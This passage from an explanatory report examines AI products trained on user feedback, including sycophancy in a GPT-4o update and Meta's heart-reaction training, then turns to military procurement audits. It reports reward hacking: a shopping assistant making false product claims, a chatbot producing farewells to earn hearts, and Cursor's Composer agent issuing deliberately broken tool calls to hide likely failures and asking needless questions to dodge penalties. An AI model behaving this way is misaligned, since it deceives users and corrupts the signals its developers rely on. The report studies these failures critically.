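In a customer service task, the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The program read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Reading reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the customers themselves didn't know the assistant had failed. Larger models might cope better with a few bad examples, but their customers still couldn't tell whether the assistant had succeeded.

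### Rating an answer after seeing the consequences

An obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could see at most the price. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. In one version, a simulated customer rated the assistant right after the conversation. In the other, the customer chose a product, learned from a simulation whether it met the requirement, and then rated the assistant.

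The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to remove the incentive to lie. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as whether the television really is 8K, and $U(s)$ the benefit to the customer. In simplified form, the two ratings estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation and $P$ is what the simulator believes without having seen it. The assistant can raise the first number by making the customer too optimistic. A lie can still change what the customer buys, but it can't change the simulator's view of how the purchase turned out.

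Customers' satisfaction rose but their actual benefit fell during training on immediate ratings, whereas both rose during training on hindsight ratings. The researchers then tested the trained models with 200 real people. They scored a purchase as −1 if it did not meet the requirement and otherwise as the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
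|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they liked the two assistants about equally. On average, those who used the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), most of the same researchers examined what the assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed it had the feature 68% of the time, up from 12% before training. When the assistant had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 21% to 85%. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still judge what was true almost as well as before, but that this judgment had largely stopped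 affecting its claims. This explains the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the models were the same.

Shopping is a favourable case for hindsight because questions such as whether a television has 8K resolution have definite answers. Nobody can simulate with much confidence what will happen if a user leaves a partner, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences would need a more elaborate method. People in their test who bought nothing received no further information, so they never found out whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

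Developers could instead wait to collect feedback until users have seen the real consequences of a chatbot's answers. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 71 conversations rated twice, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

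The change in trust was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$), but it would not be significant after correcting for the five qualities the researchers compared. One participant said that the repeated questions had made them more suspicious of flattering answers, so the survey itself may have lowered some ratings. The researchers didn't train a model on the later ratings, and it is still unknown whether real delayed feedback would work as well as the simulated kind.

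### What decides the outcome

The strongest evidence concerns delay, because Liang and colleagues changed little besides the timing of the rating and turned a harmful assistant into a useful one. The delay helped because new information arrived before the rating. Asking a traveller again an hour later is pointless if they still have no reason to doubt a false booking confirmation.

Richer feedback helps a model identify which part of an answer to change, as self-distillation shows, but Liu and colleagues' results on WildBench suggest that more detail is not always better. Detail also can't make up for information the user lacks. For example, a customer might write three paragraphs of thanks for a refund without knowing that it never went through.

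The effect of optimisation pressure is harder to isolate, because the experiments also differed in the kind of feedback they used. Those that went badly mostly trained models on simple verdicts and let them try out tactics on simulated users. The main self-distillation experiment used detailed replies and old logs, so it is unclear how much the better signal and the weaker pressure each contributed to its success. A fair test would train a model repeatedly on written replies to its own answers, include some users who enjoy flattery, and measure deception as well as helpfulness.

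Vulnerability determines which users are harmed and how easily a developer can miss the harm, but users who aren't gullible can be harmed too. The people who bought the wrong televisions were ordinary adults who believed a plausible answer they couldn't check.

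## Deployed products trained on their users' feedback

The laboratory experiments had to simulate most of their users, but companies with popular AI products have millions of real ones. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have each described what happened when they trained a product on its users' reactions. Each company chose what to measure and publish, so its account is least reliable on problems it had no reason to look for. Journalists have supplied a second account of what happened at OpenAI.

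### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by testing many small adjustments to its training separately and then combining the promising ones. During training, several reward signals score each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data.

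Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a reply for flattery, the thumbs signal adds two, and $w$ is the share of the total weight that goes to thumbs. Flattery then changes the reply's score by

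$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1.$$

Flattery loses 0.7 points at $w = 0.1$ and gains 0.2 at $w = 0.4$. Little seems to change until $w$ passes one third, after which flattering everyone gains points. Several adjustments that each shift the balance slightly can look fine when tested alone, even if together they favor flattery.

It is unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says user feedback probably amplified the problem and memory sometimes made it worse, though it has no evidence that memory did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and they say more bluntly that OpenAI put too much weight on conversations users liked. Retraining the model without the new rating signal would have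 been a good test, but neither account mentions that anyone did this.

### Good numbers and a bad feeling

Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's ability and behaviour, checked its safety, and had experienced staff chat with it. It also ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a product, on a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it.

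The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because thumbs-ups were one of its measures. If a model had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery, that flattery would also help it pass the test.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The managers gave HH's good metrics more weight than a few people's impressions.

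OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

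HH drew a hostile public reaction even though test users had liked it. The people who complain loudest are not a random sample, so most users may well have liked HH. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations, in which praise can seem deserved. After the release, users could compare screenshots and see that HH flattered other people too. This is speculation, but it fits the experiments on approval, in which people described a flattering chatbot as objective.

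OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take its testers' impressions more seriously, and let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly. Most of these changes give the designer more control. The early trials give users more say through their comments, which can convey that something is off in a way a thumbs-up can't.

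The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. In August the company released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, in a message that linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH had also done well on daily use, even though that is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up.

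Averages of any kind can also hide harm to a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A version that seriously harmed all of them would barely change the average rating. Williams and colleagues found much the same when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable. The *Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. An update that lasted a few days can't account for all these cases, and nobody knows how many would have happened anyway.

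### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's experiment shows more clearly the downside of pleasing users, because the researchers trained three versions of the same model and changed only the weight on user approval. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because they predicted whether new users would stay. When a person hearted a share of replies ten percentage points higher on the first day, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. Someone who already loves chatbots will probably both heart more replies and stay, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

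Because only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, the researchers built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had one. To test the resulting reward model, they had it score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. Han and colleagues conclude that developers can use such a score, together with other checks, to stop a release that users would like less.

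That is an impressive result, but nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts, so Goodhart's law had not yet come into play. The three new versions all gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed as follows:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
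| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model still ranked the three versions correctly, but it overstated both gains, especially the smaller one. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. The comparison is rough because the scores came from test prompts rather than the live conversations.

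The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the aggressive version about 1,280. The moderate version's gain is less certain. Han and colleagues estimate it at between 7 and 187 extra hearts per million replies, but that range is probably too narrow because their calculation treats messages as independent when one person may have sent many of them.

The paper's introduction says that the models kept their helpfulness and safety, but the table shows small losses in both. The helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28, which by the usual formula for reward models means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The drop isn't a 16% loss of helpfulness, because the score has no natural zero. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased, while almost all the loss of safety came with the first 0.1 of that weight.

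### Learning to say goodbye

The aggressive version developed a habit of saying goodbye. One user who typed gibberish got an affectionate farewell in reply after reply.

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, even though users were rewarding the pleasant conversation. Training the chatbot to earn hearts therefore made it produce farewells.

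Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking in the moderate version. That assessment seems generous, because this version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. In one sample, a user greeted it partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

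The flattering version of ChatGPT prolonged conversations too much, while Meta's model cut them short. OpenAI and Meta had both rewarded user approval, and whether a model prolonged or ended conversations depended on when users pressed the feedback button. A designer would have struggled to predict this from the reward alone.

The model did learn something from the hearts about what users wanted. The aggressive version gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a cheerful tone is often part of what users want. But the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. They favour the moderate weight, and suggest that a later system could count hearts only for replies that are already helpful. This should work better than adding the scores together, because in a sum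 a high enough hearts score can make up for a useless answer.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers have more reason to care whether an answer works than people who chat with an AI for companionship. Cursor makes a code editor whose built-in AI agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions.

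Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder, so Cursor uses real users to train its model, Composer. The company releases a version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version, all in about five hours. Because the cycle is so short, the model learns from reactions to its current behaviour, which Jackson and colleagues expect to reduce the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps.

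In an A/B test, edits by the retrained agent stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The results are encouraging, but the company gives no baseline rates or margins of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have made users happier regardless of the code's quality.

The agent found two ways to cheat:

- To read a file or run a command, Composer has to make a tool call in a particular format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks it was likely to fail, the agent learned to make a broken call on purpose, so that the failure would not count against it. The engineers fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.
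- Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Some questions are useful, but under this reward there was never a point at which asking another one became a bad idea, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed the fall and changed the reward.

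### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model, and each hack becomes a "bug report" on the training system.

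Users' objections can help correct a reward only if developers look at them. Both of Cursor's reward hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and users' objections did not stop either one. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Employees discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often the agent made edits, which they could also have done in a simulation.

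Live use did help in other ways. The engineers always had real behaviour to inspect, and they could release a correction within hours. But releasing several times a day also means that new faults can reach users that often, so the tests before each release have to be good enough to catch them.

Cursor's feedback also arrives later than a heart reaction, usually within an hour of the edit, so the programmer may already have run the code and found out whether it works. This helps for the same reason that ratings improved in Liang and colleagues' experiment when customers learned what they had bought before rating. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished work.

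### Is a kept edit a correct one?

Suppose a programmer asks for a login page and gets one that works, but the code also lets anyone who types a certain string read the customer database. If the programmer keeps the edit and doesn't send a dissatisfied reply, the task counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code, from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user finally saved to the project, a practice known as vibe coding. In another 34%, the user and the agent each wrote some of the code.

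Vibe coders kept 65.0% of the lines the agent wrote, compared with 55.9% for people who wrote code together with the agent. But per line kept, the vibe coders' code introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities as jointly written code, and 3.8 times as many as code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues suggest that vibe coders may keep more because they check less. Training a system to maximise kept edits would therefore reward it for finding users who don't check its work.

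This calls for caution because an automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and people may use vibe coding for different kinds of project. The study also compares ways of working, while Cursor compared two versions of an agent. If users in both groups of Cursor's test checked the edits equally carefully, a higher share of kept edits could still mean better code.

Users in these sessions corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages. This feedback provides much more information than hearts on one reply in a thousand, but it covers only the faults that programmers can see.

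Other problems appear long after the hour in which Cursor collects its feedback. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor. New warnings about overly complex code rose from about 8 to 23 per project per month, and 16 of the 20 categories of warning increased. Most concerned style and maintainability, but some concerned security. Part of the rise must come from people writing more code, and the study predates Composer's live training. Even so, complexity tends to burden whoever maintains the project later, who has no chance to rate the original edit.

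### Direct signals against a reward model

Unlike these companies, Kuaishou tested whether it is better to train directly on what users do or on a model that predicts it. The Chinese video company, which has 400 million daily users, made the comparison for the system that chooses which short videos people see. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a direct signal based on playing time. Because people spend longer on long videos, the program compares each viewing with the same person's viewings of videos of similar length. The top quarter by playing time count as successes, anything the user marks with a dislike counts as a failure, and the program ignores the rest.

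The alternative was a reward model that combined several goals. These are the results on Kuaishou's main app, relative to the company's previous system:

| Change in | Reward model | Direct signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

The team treats time in the app as the most important result, and the direct signals did better on that measure. The test strongly favored them because the signal was made from watch time, and the margin was only about one second a day for someone who spends an hour in the app. The reward model did far better on likes, comments and forwards.

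The OneRec Team argues that direct signals reduce reward hacking because they reflect real preferences. These signals do remove one weakness, since without a reward model there are no reward model mistakes to exploit. But watch time is still a proxy, and as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows, it can't distinguish better videos from ones that are harder to stop watching.

The experiment supports Cursor's case for training a system on reactions to its own behaviour. When the new recommender learned only from reactions to videos that an older system had chosen, time in the app rose but comments fell by 5%. When it also learned from reactions to its own choices, comments rose by 6.4%.

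In a separate test, the new recommender handled every request from a small group of users, and their views of new videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on a lighter version of it. The team calls this a critical challenge. The drop could come from the recommender's new design as well as from the reward, because both had changed since the previous system. Viewers may not have minded, but people who had just uploaded a video lost a large part of their audience, a loss that viewers' playing time could not measure.

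### Who noticed and who fixed it

| Product | Signal from users | When it arrives | Who noticed the fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Thumbs up or down | Usually within seconds | Some testers, then vocal users | OpenAI restored an older version |
| Meta AI | Hearts | Usually within seconds | Researchers reading replies | They favoured a lower weight |
| Composer | Kept edits, dissatisfied replies | Within an hour | Staff monitoring edits (for the needless questions) | Engineers changed the reward |
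| OneRec-V2 | Playing time, dislikes | By the end of the video | Researchers tracking new videos | Still to come |

Ordinary users raised concerns only about ChatGPT, and they did so by complaining in public. Their ratings had favored the behavior they complained about. This suggests that users can be good at spotting a bad specification even when their ratings helped create it, provided they have a way to say what is wrong.

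In every case, the remedy depended on the company. A thumbs-down can make one kind of reply less likely, but users can't use it to tell the developer that these ratings have too much weight or that the program is discarding failures. Someone outside the feedback loop who has the power to change the reward has to notice these problems.

Cursor's longer delay gives programmers time to run the code, but waiting doesn't help with effects that users never see. Meta could learn little about truth from users' hearts, Cursor can learn little about security from the edits users keep, and Kuaishou can learn nothing from playing time about the people who make new videos. A company can measure each of these separately, but only after someone has thought to do so.

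### OpenAI's division of authority

OpenAI has since set out in more detail how it wants to share control with users. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions because instructions don't cover every situation.

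OpenAI sets the limits on faithfulness. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this order of authority essentially unchanged.

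The Spec warns against following instructions too literally or aiming for immediate approval, which can fail people in cases they did not foresee. It also warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but the decision remains theirs. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this gives the user's reflective side a chance to influence the decision without the software deciding on its behalf.

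A user may also ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not produce one just because it guesses that the user would like it. The Spec gives the model much more freedom to adapt its style to what people prefer. Han and colleagues drew a similar line when they decided that hearts were useful mainly for tone.

The effect on third parties is less clear. OpenAI's definition of care includes attention to everyone an action affects, and the new text covers controlling side effects in more detail. But Mowshowitz points out that users can now override the rule on side effects, which they previously could not. According to an AI model consulted for the comparison, this would change little in practice because users already had a lot of latitude.

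OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. An earlier version of the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update in April 2025 that flattered users. The Spec sets out whose instructions a model should follow, but OpenAI's engineers must still decide how much a thumbs-up should count in training.

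## Audits of urgent requests from military units in the field

American units in Iraq and Afghanistan sent the Pentagon thousands of urgent requests. Unlike a thumbs-down on an AI system's answer, a written request can explain what the user lacks. Most of this record concerns general equipment, such as armour and radios, and it predates current AI, but it is still useful as the best-documented case of users specifying what they need under time pressure.

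The evidence comes mainly from three audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Its auditors could often find out when a product arrived but seldom how well it worked.

### How a request became a product

Each armed service had its own process for urgent requests, and a joint process handled needs that several services shared. GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) describes the main steps of the joint process:

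1. A unit described a gap, meaning something it couldn't do that put lives or a mission at risk.
2. Commanders in Iraq or Afghanistan endorsed the request and sent it to US Central Command, the regional headquarters, which had to endorse it too.
3. The Joint Staff, which works for the heads of the armed services, decided whether the gap was serious enough. The military calls this step validation, although it checks only the need and not the finished product.
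4. A small Pentagon office, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, assigned a service or agency as sponsor. The sponsor chose an organisation to do the work and usually paid for it.
5. That organisation bought or developed a product and delivered the first examples.

Someone then had to decide whether to make the product a permanent programme, pay for it temporarily or drop it. According to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011), the Joint Staff's policy didn't specify who was responsible for this decision.

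A unit wrote only the first description of what it needed, and commanders could change it. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) describes a request for extra armour to protect the gunners on 130 vehicles. Theatre commanders raised the number to over 15,000 and the next headquarters raised it to almost 19,000, so one unit's view of its own vehicles became the specification for thousands it had never seen.

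### Which checks were shortened

In normal procurement, the Pentagon could take up to ten months to validate a need and nearly two years to budget for it. Acquiring the equipment generally took at least two years, and sometimes decades.

For urgent requests, Congress let the defence secretary waive rules on how officials establish a requirement, test equipment and choose a contractor. This power applied when a capability gap had led to deaths in combat, and the goal was to award a contract within 15 days. But GAO found that the Pentagon had used the power only four times in five years, for a total of $170 million.

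Most of the time savings came from ordinary contracting rules that allow exceptions. In its 2012 audit, GAO compared the median number of months from validation to a signed contract:

| Shortcut | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Using an existing contract | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Letting work begin before agreeing a price | 5 | 10 |
| Choosing a contractor without competition | 6 | 10.5 |

The first two comparisons cover 38 projects and the third covers 37. Many projects used more than one shortcut, so the savings can't be added together. Organisations may also have used shortcuts mostly for products that were nearly ready. The shortcuts could cost money too, since a contractor with no competitors has less reason to keep the price down.

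Testing was also shorter. In one case, the testers asked for three to four months, but the schedule allowed eight weeks. GAO also studied a radar for detecting buried bombs. More seriously, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the radar's sponsor had decided to mass-produce it before establishing whether it was effective.

### Drafting without training

For the 2010 audit, GAO visited forces in Iraq and studied 23 requests, of which 11 were joint, six came through the Army's process and six through the Marine Corps'. The auditors had to reconstruct each case because the Pentagon's databases were too unreliable to show overall results. Because they chose cases for variety and importance, and mostly left out requests that had not yet produced anything, the sample can't be used to estimate how common the problems they found are.

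Most requests started in brigades, where the officers who drafted them had no formal training in the process. Many reviewers also had little training. Their 14-week course included an hour and a half on urgent needs, and those who took it before 2005 didn't get that instruction. Some reviewers rejected requests because of personal preference, so units had to submit the same need again. In the 13 cases with adequate records, between 6 and 446 days passed from the first draft to the theatre commander's endorsement, though the records didn't show why.

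Before the wars, the Army received at most about 20 urgent requests a year. By 2009 it was receiving about 290 a month, with no increase in headquarters staff to handle them. Army officials estimated that 97% asked for equipment the Army already had. Some units could have got what they needed faster from stocks in the theatre or through a weapons loan scheme. This shows a limit of the local knowledge that Hayek valued, because a unit can know exactly what it lacks without knowing that the next base has a spare.

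Training might have reduced misdirected requests, but it wouldn't have removed every delay. Funding problems slowed 11 of the 23 cases, and immature or complicated technology slowed 14. For example, the Army took about 500 days to supply X-ray vans for checkpoints, although the vans were already on sale and commanders had marked them as a high priority. The specification was fine, but the vans were in the last of three rounds of funding.

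### Nobody's job to report back

The joint process had no formal way for decision-makers to learn whether a product had worked. The Joint Staff proposed one in 2007, but the proposal failed, partly because the regional commands and the services each thought the other should do the reporting. The commands said they were busy running military operations and giving feedback was the services' legal duty. The services replied that the commands were the ones using the equipment.

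The Army did assess some products, but mainly against its own concerns, so joint officials couldn't tell from the assessments whether a product suited the whole theatre. If nobody reported whether a product had arrived, administrators of the Army's database closed the request 120 days after the scheduled delivery. Meta's researchers, by contrast, had to count a reply without a heart as a zero.

Both of these systems lost information that users had. A soldier could find out within a day that a radio didn't work in the mountains, but might have no way to tell the people who chose it.

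### Angel Fire

In one request, ground troops asked for a way to spot snipers on rooftops and hidden mortar teams by day or night, respond almost immediately, and review recent activity. The result was Angel Fire, a set of aircraft with cameras that watched a wide area. It came well before AI-enabled military software such as the Maven Smart System, but it was also meant to turn surveillance data into something troops could use.

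GAO traced the request through these stages:

- **November 2005:** The Marine Corps began looking for a new aerial surveillance system that it could deploy within a year.
- **July 2006:** It began trying to fund and deploy Angel Fire.
- **September 2006:** Theatre commanders endorsed the request for round-the-clock surveillance.
- **December 2006:** The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), the Pentagon's agency for countering homemade bombs, concluded that infrared sensors weren't good enough to provide surveillance at night.
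- **February 2007:** Officials finished arranging about $34.5 million. They had split the request in two because JIEDDO wasn't allowed to buy aircraft.
- **September 2007:** Angel Fire reached Iraq, 357 days after the endorsement, with cameras that worked only in daylight.
- **December 2008:** The military withdrew the request because the system did not meet it.
- **March 2009:** The four aircraft were due to return to the United States.

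Angel Fire was in the field for more than 18 months without meeting the need. JIEDDO knew about the problem nine months before delivery, and it would have been immediately obvious to anyone who requested the system's help at night. Joint officials told GAO that the military service responsible hadn't tracked how well the system worked or given them feedback after the first delivery.

The troops had stated their need well, since "around the clock" is easy to understand and check. Engineers would call this a failure of verification, because the product didn't meet its specification. The Lego-stacking arm had the opposite problem, since it did meet its specification.

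It is harder to judge whether Angel Fire was a waste of money, because GAO assessed it against the request and did not measure the value of its daytime images. A system that spots mortar teams for half the day may save lives, and buying it could have been a sensible first step while engineers worked on the sensors. JIEDDO and the Marine Corps kept investing, but later studies found that the infrared images were still too coarse.

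The Marine Corps was already looking for such a system before the formal request, so the troops may not have been the only source of the idea. Users can formally request a system after its designers have partly decided what to build.

### Poor requests and poor products

Some units asked for a particular device. Army and Marine Corps officials told GAO that they preferred units to describe the problem instead, because there might be a cheap, readily available solution that the unit had never heard of.

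One unit in Afghanistan asked for a specific camera system to watch over its bases. The system came from the Rapid Equipping Force, an Army group that supplies troops with existing technology. Army officials said units often based their requests on what this group offered them. Such a request shows that the unit liked a product, but it is much weaker evidence that the unit would have specified it on its own. The cameras may still have been a good choice.

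Requests could also be too detailed. In the 2012 audit, GAO describes a team that was developing a bomb detector and had to go back to officials in Afghanistan to clarify overly prescriptive requirements. The team delivered the detector in 14 months and considered its contact with the troops one of the main reasons for its success.

Other requests were clear, but nobody could meet them. In May 2005, forces in Iraq asked for bomb-disposal suits and helmets with night vision. The Army helped develop a prototype, which failed. JIEDDO took over the request in 2007 and still had no successful prototype when GAO reported in 2010.

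Even a product that does the job may be hard to keep in service. Troops in remote parts of Afghanistan needed supplies dropped accurately where roads were poor or dangerous. The first solution, a guided parachute system called Screamer, had a history of success and could be supplied quickly, but officials said it could not be supported over time. Officials chose another system, Firefly, for the longer term. Because Screamer was a deliberate stopgap, this looks more like good planning than failure. Still, its users could not have judged its long-term upkeep from a few successful drops.

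Some equipment also needs people whom the original specification leaves out. Marines in Iraq had scanners and databases for identifying suspects, but their battalions did not have enough trained staff to run them well. In 2007 the Marines made an urgent request for technical support from 17 contractors, who would manage the networks and databases. The contractors arrived within 177 days. This is one of the closest cases to modern AI.

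Training officers to write better requests would have helped with the camera system and the bomb detector, but not with Angel Fire, where someone needed to compare the product with the request and act on the result.

The Pentagon's big success was the mine-resistant vehicle. Manufacturers built 6,935 of them in little more than a year, which GAO attributes partly to simple, flexible requirements that allowed more than one design, and partly to mature technology. Users could state the need, which was to survive an explosion, and leave the design to companies, several of which knew how to build a vehicle that helped.

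### Thirty-one organisations

In 2011, GAO identified at least 31 organisations with a significant role in meeting urgent needs. They had spent or received at least $76.9 billion over six years, almost four fifths of it for mine-resistant vehicles and JIEDDO. The organisations reported these figures themselves and some gave none, so the true total was probably higher.

Having many ways to submit a request lets users try another if one fails, but it can also lead organisations to duplicate each other's work. Eight of the organisations worked on intelligence and surveillance and five on countering homemade bombs, often without knowing what the others were doing. The Army and the Marine Corps each developed a roller that a vehicle pushes ahead of it to set off mines. A Marine Corps roller cost about $85,000, and an Army one between $77,000 and $225,000. Officials disagreed about which was better,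 and nobody had tested them side by side.

Both services may have had good reasons for their design, but each could learn only from its own users, who had little experience of the alternative. Most of the organisations said they didn't collect all the data they needed to judge their products, and one described its evidence of success as "largely anecdotal". Cursor's comparison of two agents was short, and Cursor published few details of it, but it was a better test than the military ran on its mine rollers.

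Combining requests could help. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell noticed that eight requests for surveillance and base protection overlapped, and worked with Central Command, JIEDDO and the Army to combine them into one adjustable system. The system reached the field about six months after receiving funding. No single base could have specified it, because none could see what the others had asked for.

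### Meeting a two-year target

The 2012 audit had the best sampling of the three. GAO started with the 70 joint needs that the Joint Staff had validated between April 2008 and December 2010. The auditors took all 14 that were expected to cost more than $100 million and 14 chosen at random from the rest, then dropped three. The remaining 25 needs led to 45 projects. For 30 of these, GAO had dates from validation to actual or expected delivery.

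Of those 30 projects, 26 met the Pentagon's two-year target or expected to, but 19 fell behind their own schedules, 12 of them by at least three months. Nine projects had not delivered anything yet, so their results are forecasts by organisations that were often late.

The target was also generous. Guidance from 2004 defined the most urgent needs as those requiring an answer within 120 days. Officials found this limit difficult to meet and informally extended it to two years. Only three of the 30 projects delivered within six months, so at most three could have met the original limit. The 2012 figures also exclude the time a unit spent drafting its request and getting it endorsed, which had taken more than a year in one of the earlier cases.

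Angel Fire would have passed the two-year test easily. Delivery time is a proxy for helping troops, but an organisation can improve it by delivering something inadequate. There is no evidence that anyone did this deliberately. Still, an organisation that has to report when a product arrives, but not whether it works, has a reason to care more about delivery time.

### Talking to users after the request

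The same audit offers some evidence that continued contact helps. Of the 21 projects that had delivered a product, 10 had worked with Central Command to refine the requirements after receiving the task. Their median delivery time was 7.5 months, compared with 16 months for the other 11.

The two groups took a median of 4 and 5 months to sign contracts, so most of the difference arose later, during building, testing and delivery. Discussing the requirements may have prevented mistakes that would have taken months to correct. The teams that talked to Central Command may also have been better run or had easier projects. With so few projects and no random assignment, the audit can't separate these explanations, but the pattern fits von Hippel's examples of users and engineers passing a problem back and forth.

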